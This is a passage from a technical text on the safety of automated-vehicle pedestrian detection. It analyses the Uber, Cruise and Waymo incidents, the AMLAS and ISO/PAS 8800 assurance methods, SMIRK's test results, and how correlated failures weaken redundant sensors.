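A system can meet an overall limit on missed detections and still miss people in one group too often. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a system that detects people on a track and may miss at most 1 in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million people with dark skin. The average meets the limit as long as slightly more than half of the people have light skin, even though the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. The paper therefore requires evidence that the system meets the limit for each group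 separately. This requirement is the equivalent, for perception, of the European proposal that no category of road user should face more harm than before. Testing each group separately takes much more data.

Miss rates for single images also differ from miss rates for encounters, because a pedestrian has the same coat, posture and background in successive images, and whatever caused the first miss will often cause the next. At a threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN missed 8.14 percent of pedestrians. If errors in successive images were independent, the probability of missing the same pedestrian five times in a row would be 0.0814⁵, or about one in 280,000, well within the target of one in 100,000. The real probability could be far higher, so developers have to measure it on image sequences.

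### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's ADS was driving, with a human operator on board to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no sensor or system faults. The table gives the sequence of events from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

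| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
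| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The perception system's error was to keep changing the object's label without ever settling on "pedestrian". The tracker's design made that error much worse. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

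The system had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the car was travelling at 72 km/h, 74 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 metres.

When the software finally recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a second design decision delayed braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. At 40 km/h, the robotaxi would cover 11.1 of the 12 metres to the pedestrian by the van during the same pause. After the pause, Uber's system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard, because its designers had ruled out emergency braking when it would make a crash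 less severe but not prevent it. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Uber was relying on the operator, who had looked down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable.

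### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h, stopped, then pulled forward about six metres with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the incident.

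Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the car's main weakness was prediction. The car had tracked her correctly as she crossed its lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether other road users would cross the car's path, so it did not prepare for that collision. After the Nissan hit her, the car classified and tracked her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before hitting her because it detected occupied space ahead.

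Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her. She had only just landed in its lane by then, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that stopping in time was physically possible and that the car had missed several earlier signs of danger. It had also accelerated while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Exponent's timing leaves no time to react to the fall. Koopman's argument is stronger for the seconds before it, when a cautious driver could have slowed for a person stranded in traffic.

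The second movement had different causes. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for collision detection picked up little of her except a raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind but to pull over after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led it to look for another place to stop. It set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the situation.

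The wrong position was a perception error, and the wrong lane edge was a map error. Letting the car move after it hit a person whose location was uncertain was a design choice. Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. So better classification alone would not have prevented the dragging.

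Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driving systems and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven little more than five million miles when the crash happened, so road mileage alone was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise then failed as an organisation when it briefed regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings, but Cruise relied on a video to show it and didn't point it out. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

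### Waymo's gates and chains, 2025

Waymo's recall in May 2025 involved a pattern of less serious collisions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 that included these crashes, and The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that several involved "clearly visible objects".

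A detector may have difficulty with an object that a person sees clearly. A chain across an entrance covers few pixels, reflects few laser pulses, and may be rare in the training data. Or the detector may find the chain and the planner may give it too little weight, perhaps to avoid braking for false alarms. That problem calls for a different response rather than better perception. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the object "or" how it responded, and gave no further cause. The public record therefore does not show how much of this failure was due to perception and how much to design.

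Waymo had identified the problem before the investigation began and was already working on software updates, but several more collisions followed. It started installing the final update in November 2024 and finished updating every affected vehicle on 26 December. Its Safety Board decided on a recall only in May 2025, to meet reporting obligations.

Later recalls show that a vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a vehicle on faster roads may detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on motorway construction zones, lists both failure to recognise the zone and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better detector would not fix the response to the flooded lane, and it might fix only some of the construction-zone errors.

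## Specifying, training and testing the perception model

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, largely leaves each project to decide how good its detector has to be. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for detailed rules on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document therefore describes a life cycle and the principles of a safety argument. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that the standards still do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

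AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is more specific about the steps. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the model has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can measure on a model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
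4. Train candidate models and choose one.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Install the model in the larger system and check that it still meets the requirements.

A failure at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. Two published examples illustrate these stages. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a paper for the British standards body BSI, works through a camera-based detector for stop signs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides the code, data and full safety case of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator.

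### From a hazard to a number

In the stop-sign example, the hazard is a vehicle that drives into a junction without stopping. Analysts first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, then divide this by the number of signs the vehicle will pass to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera takes many frames of each sign, they also work out how many frames the rest of the system needs before it can act. They then calculate how far away the sign must be for the vehicle to stop comfortably with poor brakes on a bad road. This analysis gives three requirements. Within 80 metres, the detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames that contain one. It must also keep false detections to less than 1 percent of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

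Hawkins does not state the permitted number of missed signs, so a reader cannot check that 95 percent follows from it. A detector could also meet the 95 percent requirement either by missing an occasional frame of every sign, which is harmless, or by finding 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never finding the twentieth, in which case the car drives through that junction. For the limit on false signs, a 1 percent rate at ten frames a second means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, which later software has to filter out.

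For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They judged the missed pedestrian easy to control because the driver can still brake, and ghost braking almost impossible to control. In a robotaxi, nobody can correct either error. Their requirements include 93 percent accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. They took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in simulation, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of injuries. It would be far too low for a robotaxi if the model missed the same people in frame after frame.

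The list of requirements also grows during the project. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving requirements from the safety analysis, the definition of the inputs and, later, weaknesses engineers discover in operation.

### Requirements for the data

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the stop-sign detector, relevant images come from a camera like the vehicle's and show signs found on British roads. Complete data cover every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and obscured and damaged signs. Accurate labels enclose the whole sign even when a branch hides part of it. Balanced data contain equal numbers of each sign.

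Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins distinguishes four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obscuration and damage, which makes up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The example starts with about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, which is too few to show each kind in every combination. Some combinations may never occur, but the example also had too few images of heavy rain. The engineers fill the gap with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. The evidence for those conditions then depends on how realistic the synthetic images are, and Hawkins relies on random checks to assess this.

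The images in the example also come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that Britain does not use. They merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs.

For the van scene, one data requirement could be that the dataset includes pedestrians at every stage of emerging from behind a vehicle, labelled from the first frame in which any part of them is visible. Annotators also need a rule for marking the position of a partly hidden person. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* suggests recording the part of the body closest to the road, which for this pedestrian might be a foot.

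### Splitting the data and training the model

Engineers train models on development data, compare them on internal test data, and keep verification data for a final test. They need this separate set because each time developers choose the model with the best internal test score, they partly select for luck, so the score overstates the model's performance. People other than the developers should therefore collect the verification data and run the final test. Unlike the development data, the verification data need not be balanced. Paterson and colleagues want it to include a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

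Splitting video frames at random would put nearly identical frames in both the training and test data. Borg and colleagues went further than keeping each video's frames together. They also divided their simulator's eight human figures, using three for development, two for internal testing and three for verification (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker). The verification set contains 208,884 images, but nearly all of them show the same three figures, so it tests variation in distance and angle much better than variation in people.

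SMIRK uses a standard detector, YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters. Borg and colleagues trained it for ten passes through the data and set the score threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections to about one per 1,000 images. In the stop-sign example, the engineers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, produce many candidates, and pick the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. This is a safety decision because someone has to judge how many false stops to accept in exchange for one fewer missed sign. AMLAS requires the engineers to record the reasons for their choice.

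### What SMIRK's tests found

A team that had no part in developing the model ran the verification tests. The table compares the model alone with the model plus a filter that rejects unfamiliar objects.

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
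| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the top row understate performance because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without pedestrians. Without the filter, the model detected the pedestrian in 99.9 percent of the images that contained one. It failed only the limit on false detections. Adding the filter brought false detections within that limit but caused many more missed pedestrians.

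The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. The system recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time, but the car hit two of them. One started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second. The other started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the collision. A better detector could not have prevented either collision, just as it could not prevent one when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres in front of the robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h.

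This work used only simulated country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, so the results provide little evidence about city driving. They are still useful because few developers publish every step from hazard to test result. A developer who later compresses the model to fit the vehicle's computer also has to repeat the tests on the compressed version.

### Why mean average precision is a poor safety measure

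Researchers usually evaluate detectors by mean average precision. To decide whether a predicted box is correct, they divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and commonly accept the box if the result is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all confidence thresholds as a number between 0 and 1, and mean average precision is the mean of these numbers across object classes.

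Hawkins replaces the three stop-sign requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This makes models easy to compare, but a detector that misses signs can still score well if it reports few false ones. Hawkins therefore asks engineers to justify the claim that meeting the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues use the same threshold in their example but warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance. The score also treats errors of the same kind alike, although according to the AMLAS guidance, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30.

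SMIRK shows that a model can score well and still often miss pedestrians in particular situations. When pedestrians were entering or leaving the camera's view, so that their boxes touched the edge of the image, the model alone had an average precision of 0.929, which would pass a threshold of 0.90. Yet at the score threshold the system used, the model missed the pedestrian in 165 of 1,031 such images, or 16 percent, compared with an overall miss rate of 0.18 percent. Within 50 metres, it also missed pedestrians in 165 images in total, so these partly visible people probably account for all of its close misses.

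The score can also be too harsh. For a child nearly 80 metres away, the model sometimes drew a box that counted as a false detection because it overlapped the true box too little, even though braking for it would have been the right response.

A more useful measure gives weight to the misses that matter for braking. At 40 km/h, the robotaxi needs 14.4 metres to stop, including its half-second delay. Missing a pedestrian at 60 metres costs nothing if the detector finds them at 40. Finding them at 14 metres instead of 15 turns a near miss into a collision. Engineers can express this through the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed:

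weighted miss rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in frame i and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is larger when less time remains before a collision. Suppose a test has 100 frames with under two seconds to collision, each with a weight of 1, and 900 earlier frames, each with a weight of 0.1. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 20 of the earlier frames has a weighted miss rate of 1.1 percent, while one that misses the pedestrian in 20 of the later frames has a weighted rate of 10.5 percent, although both have an unweighted rate of 2 percent. The pedestrian by the van appears only 1.1 seconds ahead of the vehicle, so every frame of that encounter would have a weight of 1.

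A convenient choice of weights could hide a weakness, so it is safer to publish the counts for each range of distance or time alongside the weighted figure. SMIRK's requirements do part of this by setting separate limits within 50 and 80 metres and applying them only when a collision is less than four seconds away.

Results also need to be reported separately for each group and condition, as the differences between pedestrians in European cities showed. With the filter on, SMIRK missed children in 0.8 percent of images within 50 metres but in 24 percent beyond 80 metres. Its requirements do not cover the longer distance, where misses would hardly matter at 40 km/h but could matter a great deal on a fast road.

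### Five misses in a row

Even a weighted miss rate describes frames, while the safety target describes encounters. Suppose the robotaxi has five frames in which to detect the pedestrian by the van, and the model misses 10 percent of pedestrians in each frame. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all five is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

This is one in 100,000 encounters, exactly the limit for the whole vehicle. But suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is invisible to the model in every frame, perhaps because their coat blends into the van. The probability of five misses becomes

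0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00101

The true failure rate is now about one in 1,000 encounters, a hundred times higher. The average miss rate per frame has risen only from 10 to 10.09 percent, a difference that an ordinary test would not reveal. Cutting the miss rate for everyone else from 10 percent to 1 percent would still leave the failure rate at about one in 1,000.

SMIRK's results show that misses cluster. The model alone missed the pedestrian in 0.14 percent of images with a pedestrian within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about 2 in every 100,000 five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 132, roughly 70 times as many, even in a simulator with constant weather and an empty road.

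Tests of complete encounters can reveal this clustering, but only if they include enough different people. A test needs about 3,000 pedestrians to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the invisible ones, and further footage of the same pedestrians adds almost nothing. A second sensor helps only to the extent that it detects people the first one misses.

### Calibrated scores and uncertainty

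If a network could signal when it was likely to be wrong, the vehicle could slow down or rely on other sensors. The simplest signal is the confidence score attached to each bounding box, but it is useful only if it is well calibrated, that is, if it matches the box's chance of being correct.

Engineers can often correct overconfident scores after training. The network first computes a raw number z for a box, and a standard formula converts it into a score:

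score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 1, a raw number of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. With T = 2, it gives 0.75. In temperature scaling, engineers choose the T that brings the scores closest to the accuracy measured on held-out data. This correction doesn't change the order of the boxes, so the detector finds no additional pedestrians. At best, the scores are then right on average for data like those used to set T. They can still be wrong at night. Even when the average is correct, they can be too high for half-hidden people and too low for everyone else.

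A Bayesian neural network estimates uncertainty by using a range of plausible values for each of its adjustable numbers instead of a single value. Engineers run it several times on the same input, with different values drawn from those ranges, and look at how much the outputs vary. They can also estimate uncertainty by training several ordinary networks and comparing their outputs. Wide disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the outputs are right, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

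### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's filter is meant to detect objects unlike anything in the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Borg and colleagues trained the autoencoder on their development images. It rebuilds familiar objects well but unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images suggests that the object is unfamiliar.

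The autoencoder worked better on the contents of the detection box, stretched to a standard shape, than on the whole camera image, where the background obscured the differences between objects. It remained unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. The pedestrian by the van would be within 10 metres in less than 0.2 seconds.

In the verification tests, the filter rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. It also rejected people, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. About nine in ten of the additional misses were of the male road worker, who was missed in 2,600 images, up from 54. The businesswoman was missed in 87, up from 74. The development data had contained no road workers. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so one wrong decision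 removes the person from all later frames. This helps to explain why sequences with repeated misses became much more common.

SMIRK still met its limits, but robotaxi developers should not copy its design. It does not brake for unfamiliar objects, which is defensible when a driver is watching the road. Without a driver, it would be safer to treat an unfamiliar object in the vehicle's path as an obstacle and accept more unnecessary braking. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to detector error. An autoencoder may reconstruct an image of a dark coat in low sun well even though the detector misses the person wearing it.

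### What formal verification can prove

Tests cover only the images that engineers try. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. For an image classifier f, an image x and a limit ε, engineers might prove that

f(x with fog of strength s) = f(x) for every s from 0 to ε

Paterson and colleagues propose DeepCert, a tool that combines tests with proofs of this kind. It guarantees that no amount of simulated fog below ε will change the label of any image in the verification set. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps a mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues call the matching plot in their paper illustrative, so it is best read as a demonstration of the method rather than as evidence about a real detector.

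The proof is rigorous, but it covers only images derived from those in the verification set, so it does not apply to a pedestrian who looks different from all of them. It also covers only fog that behaves like the mathematical model, and somebody still has to show which real fog corresponds to a level of 0.5. A detector needs a separate proof that its box will not disappear, because a proof about labels assumes that the box is there. Finally, the computation grows so quickly with network size that, according to Paterson and colleagues, current methods cannot handle many of the networks used in industry. Formal verification can therefore support the tests in selected cases but cannot replace them.

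### Perception contracts

Another approach is to assume that perception will make errors and work out how large they can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe. A perception contract specifies, for every true situation, which readings the perception system may give. Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away and the contract allows readings from 17 to 23 metres. If the controller keeps a safe gap for every reading in that range, an error of up to 3 metres is harmless.

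Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define this with two conditions. Let x be the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, e the environment, such as the weather, h the perception system and M(x) the set of readings the contract allows. The first condition is conformance, which requires every actual reading to be in the allowed set:

h(x, e) ∈ M(x)

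The other is correctness. Let g be the controller, f the equation for how the vehicle moves, and R a set of safe states in which a suitable controller can always keep the vehicle. Then every allowed reading y must lead to another state in R:

f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every y in M(x)

Engineers can check these conditions before launch, when they know the true state. On the road the vehicle has only the reading, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse, to find the range of true states that could have produced that reading. If the system reads 23 metres and errors can reach 3 metres either way, the true distance could be anywhere from 20 to 26 metres. Their method has the controller act on the most dangerous state in the range, here 20 metres.

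They tested the method in simulation on a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, but in no others. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the time to finish them by an average of only 2.8 percent.

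Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if the contract covers the perception system's real errors, but their contract did not always cover them. They used a Bayesian neural network to learn the range of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings. On held-out data, the true state fell inside this range 91.2 percent of the time. In the 12 scenarios that the method could not make safe, the true state had fallen outside it. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the data used to learn the contract, which, like the perception network's training data, can lack a rare triggering condition.

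A contract of this kind is also easier to apply to errors in distance than to missed pedestrians. When the detector draws no box beside the van, the true state could be an empty road or a pedestrian it missed. To allow for a missed pedestrian, the car would have to slow down, which is sensible beside a parked van but impractical everywhere a pedestrian could conceivably be.

### Keeping requirements and evidence in step

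Each AMLAS stage produces part of the written argument. For example, engineers claim that their data are sufficient, give evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and link the claim to the requirement it supports. The full method calls for 34 documents and other items, and SMIRK needed all of them for a single function on an empty simulated road. Updating this record is difficult when the model, sensors and rules keep changing.

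For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies and three research institutes. They use "requirements debt" for requirements that have become incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date, and that someone will eventually have to repair. For instance, engineers retrain a model, and it starts behaving in ways that the written requirements do not describe. Updates then arrive faster than the team can validate them. A new camera or lidar changes the range and resolution of the data, and if the team postpones recalibration, the software combines measurements that no longer match.

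Some requirements are never written down. When a perception system begins to predict where people will go, everyone may assume a certain accuracy and reaction time, but engineers can't test for them without a written limit. Rules also differ between markets, so companies have to maintain several versions of the same requirements. One engineering manager said that safety tests were being "fine-tuned for each and every country".

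Saeeda and Abraham drew most of their participants from the Swedish car industry, and interviews cannot show how common these problems are or whether they have caused crashes. But the interviews do show how a safety argument can become wrong without anyone making an obvious mistake.

One of SMIRK's tests uses a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement allows at most 1 percent of five-frame sequences to have two or more frames in which the model misses a pedestrian, while the test report applies a limit of 3 percent. With the filter on, the result was 2.3 percent, so the system passed the test but did not meet the requirement.

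## Designing the vehicle so that one error does not cause a crash

Even a well-tested detector will sometimes miss a pedestrian, so engineers design the rest of the vehicle to keep that miss from causing a collision. They add sensors that fail for different reasons, process the data in separate channels, check each planned path before the vehicle follows it, and give the vehicle a way to stop when it cannot go on. These safeguards work only if whatever caused the first error has not also disabled them.

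### Cameras, lidar and radar

The three main types of sensor have different weaknesses. Glare and darkness degrade camera images, and software has to estimate distance from a flat picture. Fog, rain and surfaces that absorb light weaken lidar's signal. Radar works in darkness and most weather, but its waves can bounce between surfaces and produce "ghost" objects.

A second type of sensor helps most against bad light and weather, and less against a fault in something the sensors share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of them. If vibration shifts a camera's mounting, for example, the camera and lidar may place the same pedestrian in different positions. Possenti and colleagues also point out that combining sensor data can hide a fault without identifying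 the faulty sensor. The vehicle may then drive on normally with no backup left, so it needs separate software to diagnose its sensors.

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and microphones. According to Waymo (2024), their fields of view overlap all around the vehicle and reach up to 500 metres. Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operations with this system in February. Electrek reported that it has 42 percent fewer sensors than the previous generation, which had 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo has therefore cut costs by using fewer sensors while keeping cameras, lidar and radar.

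### The case for cameras alone

Tesla relies on cameras alone. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* describes Tesla's 2021 decision to remove radar from American-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, and notes that the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long criticised lidar as too expensive. Tesla later dropped ultrasonic sensors too.

The argument from scale concerns maps as well as sensor prices. Contrary Research says that companies such as Waymo first map a new city in detail using cars with safety drivers, which can take months, and then must keep the map current. Tesla says its software can drive anywhere without such a map. If that works, Tesla can expand faster and at lower cost, and a larger fleet will also record more of the rare situations that training data lack. Koopman, in *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, treats the decision to use lidar as a trade-off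 between sensor cost, fleet size, operating area and machine-learning strategy, so comparing sensors alone can't settle it.

Musk also argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. In a 2025 post quoted by Electrek, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said this ambiguity increases risk and is why Waymo's cars cannot drive on highways. Electrek called the highway claim false because Waymo had been testing driverless cars on freeways with its employees for years.

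Whether a second sensor makes a vehicle safer depends on how the vehicle combines the two when they disagree. Suppose two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independently of each other. If the vehicle brakes only when both report a pedestrian, it will miss about two in 1,000, more than with one sensor. If it brakes when either reports a pedestrian, it will miss one in a million, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both. Musk is right that a second sensor can make a vehicle less safe, but only if engineers choose a poor rule or the false alarms become dangerous. Removing the second sensor ends the disagreement but leaves the camera's errors, which the vehicle is then less likely to detect.

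### The case for several types of sensor

Waymo argues that different sensors work under different conditions. CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its radar works in severe weather and gives the system more time to identify an object. Waymo also combines the data from its cameras, lidar and radar, so weak evidence from different sensors can add up. A camera image of a person's shoulder beside a van and a few lidar reflections from the same place may together be enough to detect a pedestrian whom neither sensor would detect alone.

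Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems that was part of Intel, objects to relying on a single model of the world built from all the sensors together. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* calls sensors used this way complementary, because the system needs all of them to build the model. Mobileye instead builds one model from cameras and another from radar and lidar. According to its *True Redundancy*, it has developed one vehicle that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone, and it combines the two systems in the production vehicle. Mobileye therefore agrees with Tesla that cameras can be enough to drive with, but it adds the radar and lidar system to make the average time between failures much longer.

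*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) uses the example of mud on the front camera to present Intel's case for separate sensor channels. A system designed to need all its sensors may be unable to interpret the road without that camera, while a separate radar and lidar channel can keep working.

The available tests support using several sensor types, although a single cause can impair two of them at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that shifting or tilting a camera rarely led to a safety violation, because lidar data corrected the error. The same faults in a lidar were among the most dangerous. The fused system had come to depend on its lidar, much as Weast warned. Strong light was also dangerous because it overexposed the cameras and saturated the lidar at the same time. The tests did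 not compare Tesla and Waymo vehicles on the same roads, so they don't show which company's vehicles are safer.

### When two channels fail together

In the van scene, suppose a camera channel and a separate radar and lidar channel each fail to report the pedestrian in time in one encounter out of 1,000. The vehicle brakes if either one reports the pedestrian. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

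0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. This is ten times better than the target of one collision in 100,000 encounters. But suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as low sun shining directly into the sensors. The joint failure rate becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

This is about five times the target, and almost all of it comes from the common cause, so making the independent failures rarer would hardly help. Meeting the target would require cutting the common-cause share to about 0.9 percent, or reducing each channel's total failure rate to just under one in 5,000 while keeping the share at 5 percent. Adding a third channel would not help when a single cause makes all three fail.

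Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general version of this calculation. If each channel fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is approximately ρp + p². A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means the channels always fail together. The table applies the formula to the van scene.

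| Correlation between failures | Joint failures per million encounters | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | One tenth |
| 0.009 | 10 | Equal |
| 0.05 | 51 | 5 times |
| 0.58 | 581 | 58 times |

The last correlation comes from an experiment in which Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or the subjects of small photographs, then measured how often both were wrong about the same image. With the same training data, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. With separate training data, it was still 0.57 to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 to 0.66 for photographs. Giving the networks different designs or starting values made almost no difference.

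Networks can share weaknesses because the same images are hard for all of them, and because separate datasets can have the same gaps. If neither dataset contains many people emerging from behind vans, or if both teams of annotators label only fully visible pedestrians, two networks can learn the same weakness even when trained on entirely different images. Networks can make the same errors even when they are highly confident. The correlation between their errors was at least 0.99 in the eighth of the images where they were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the eighth where they were least confident.

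The tasks were simple, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. They imitated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digit from several directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to treat the failures as independent. They could also train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made the individual networks less accurate.

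### Testing for independence

Mobileye proposed separate channels partly to make testing feasible. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider three subsystems that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p and reports a false one with the same probability, the majority makes either error with probability at most 6cp². The factor c is 1 if the subsystems fail independently and 2 if joint failures are up to twice as likely as independence would predict. When c is small, they calculate that about 100,000 hours of data could support a target of one dangerous error in a billion hours.

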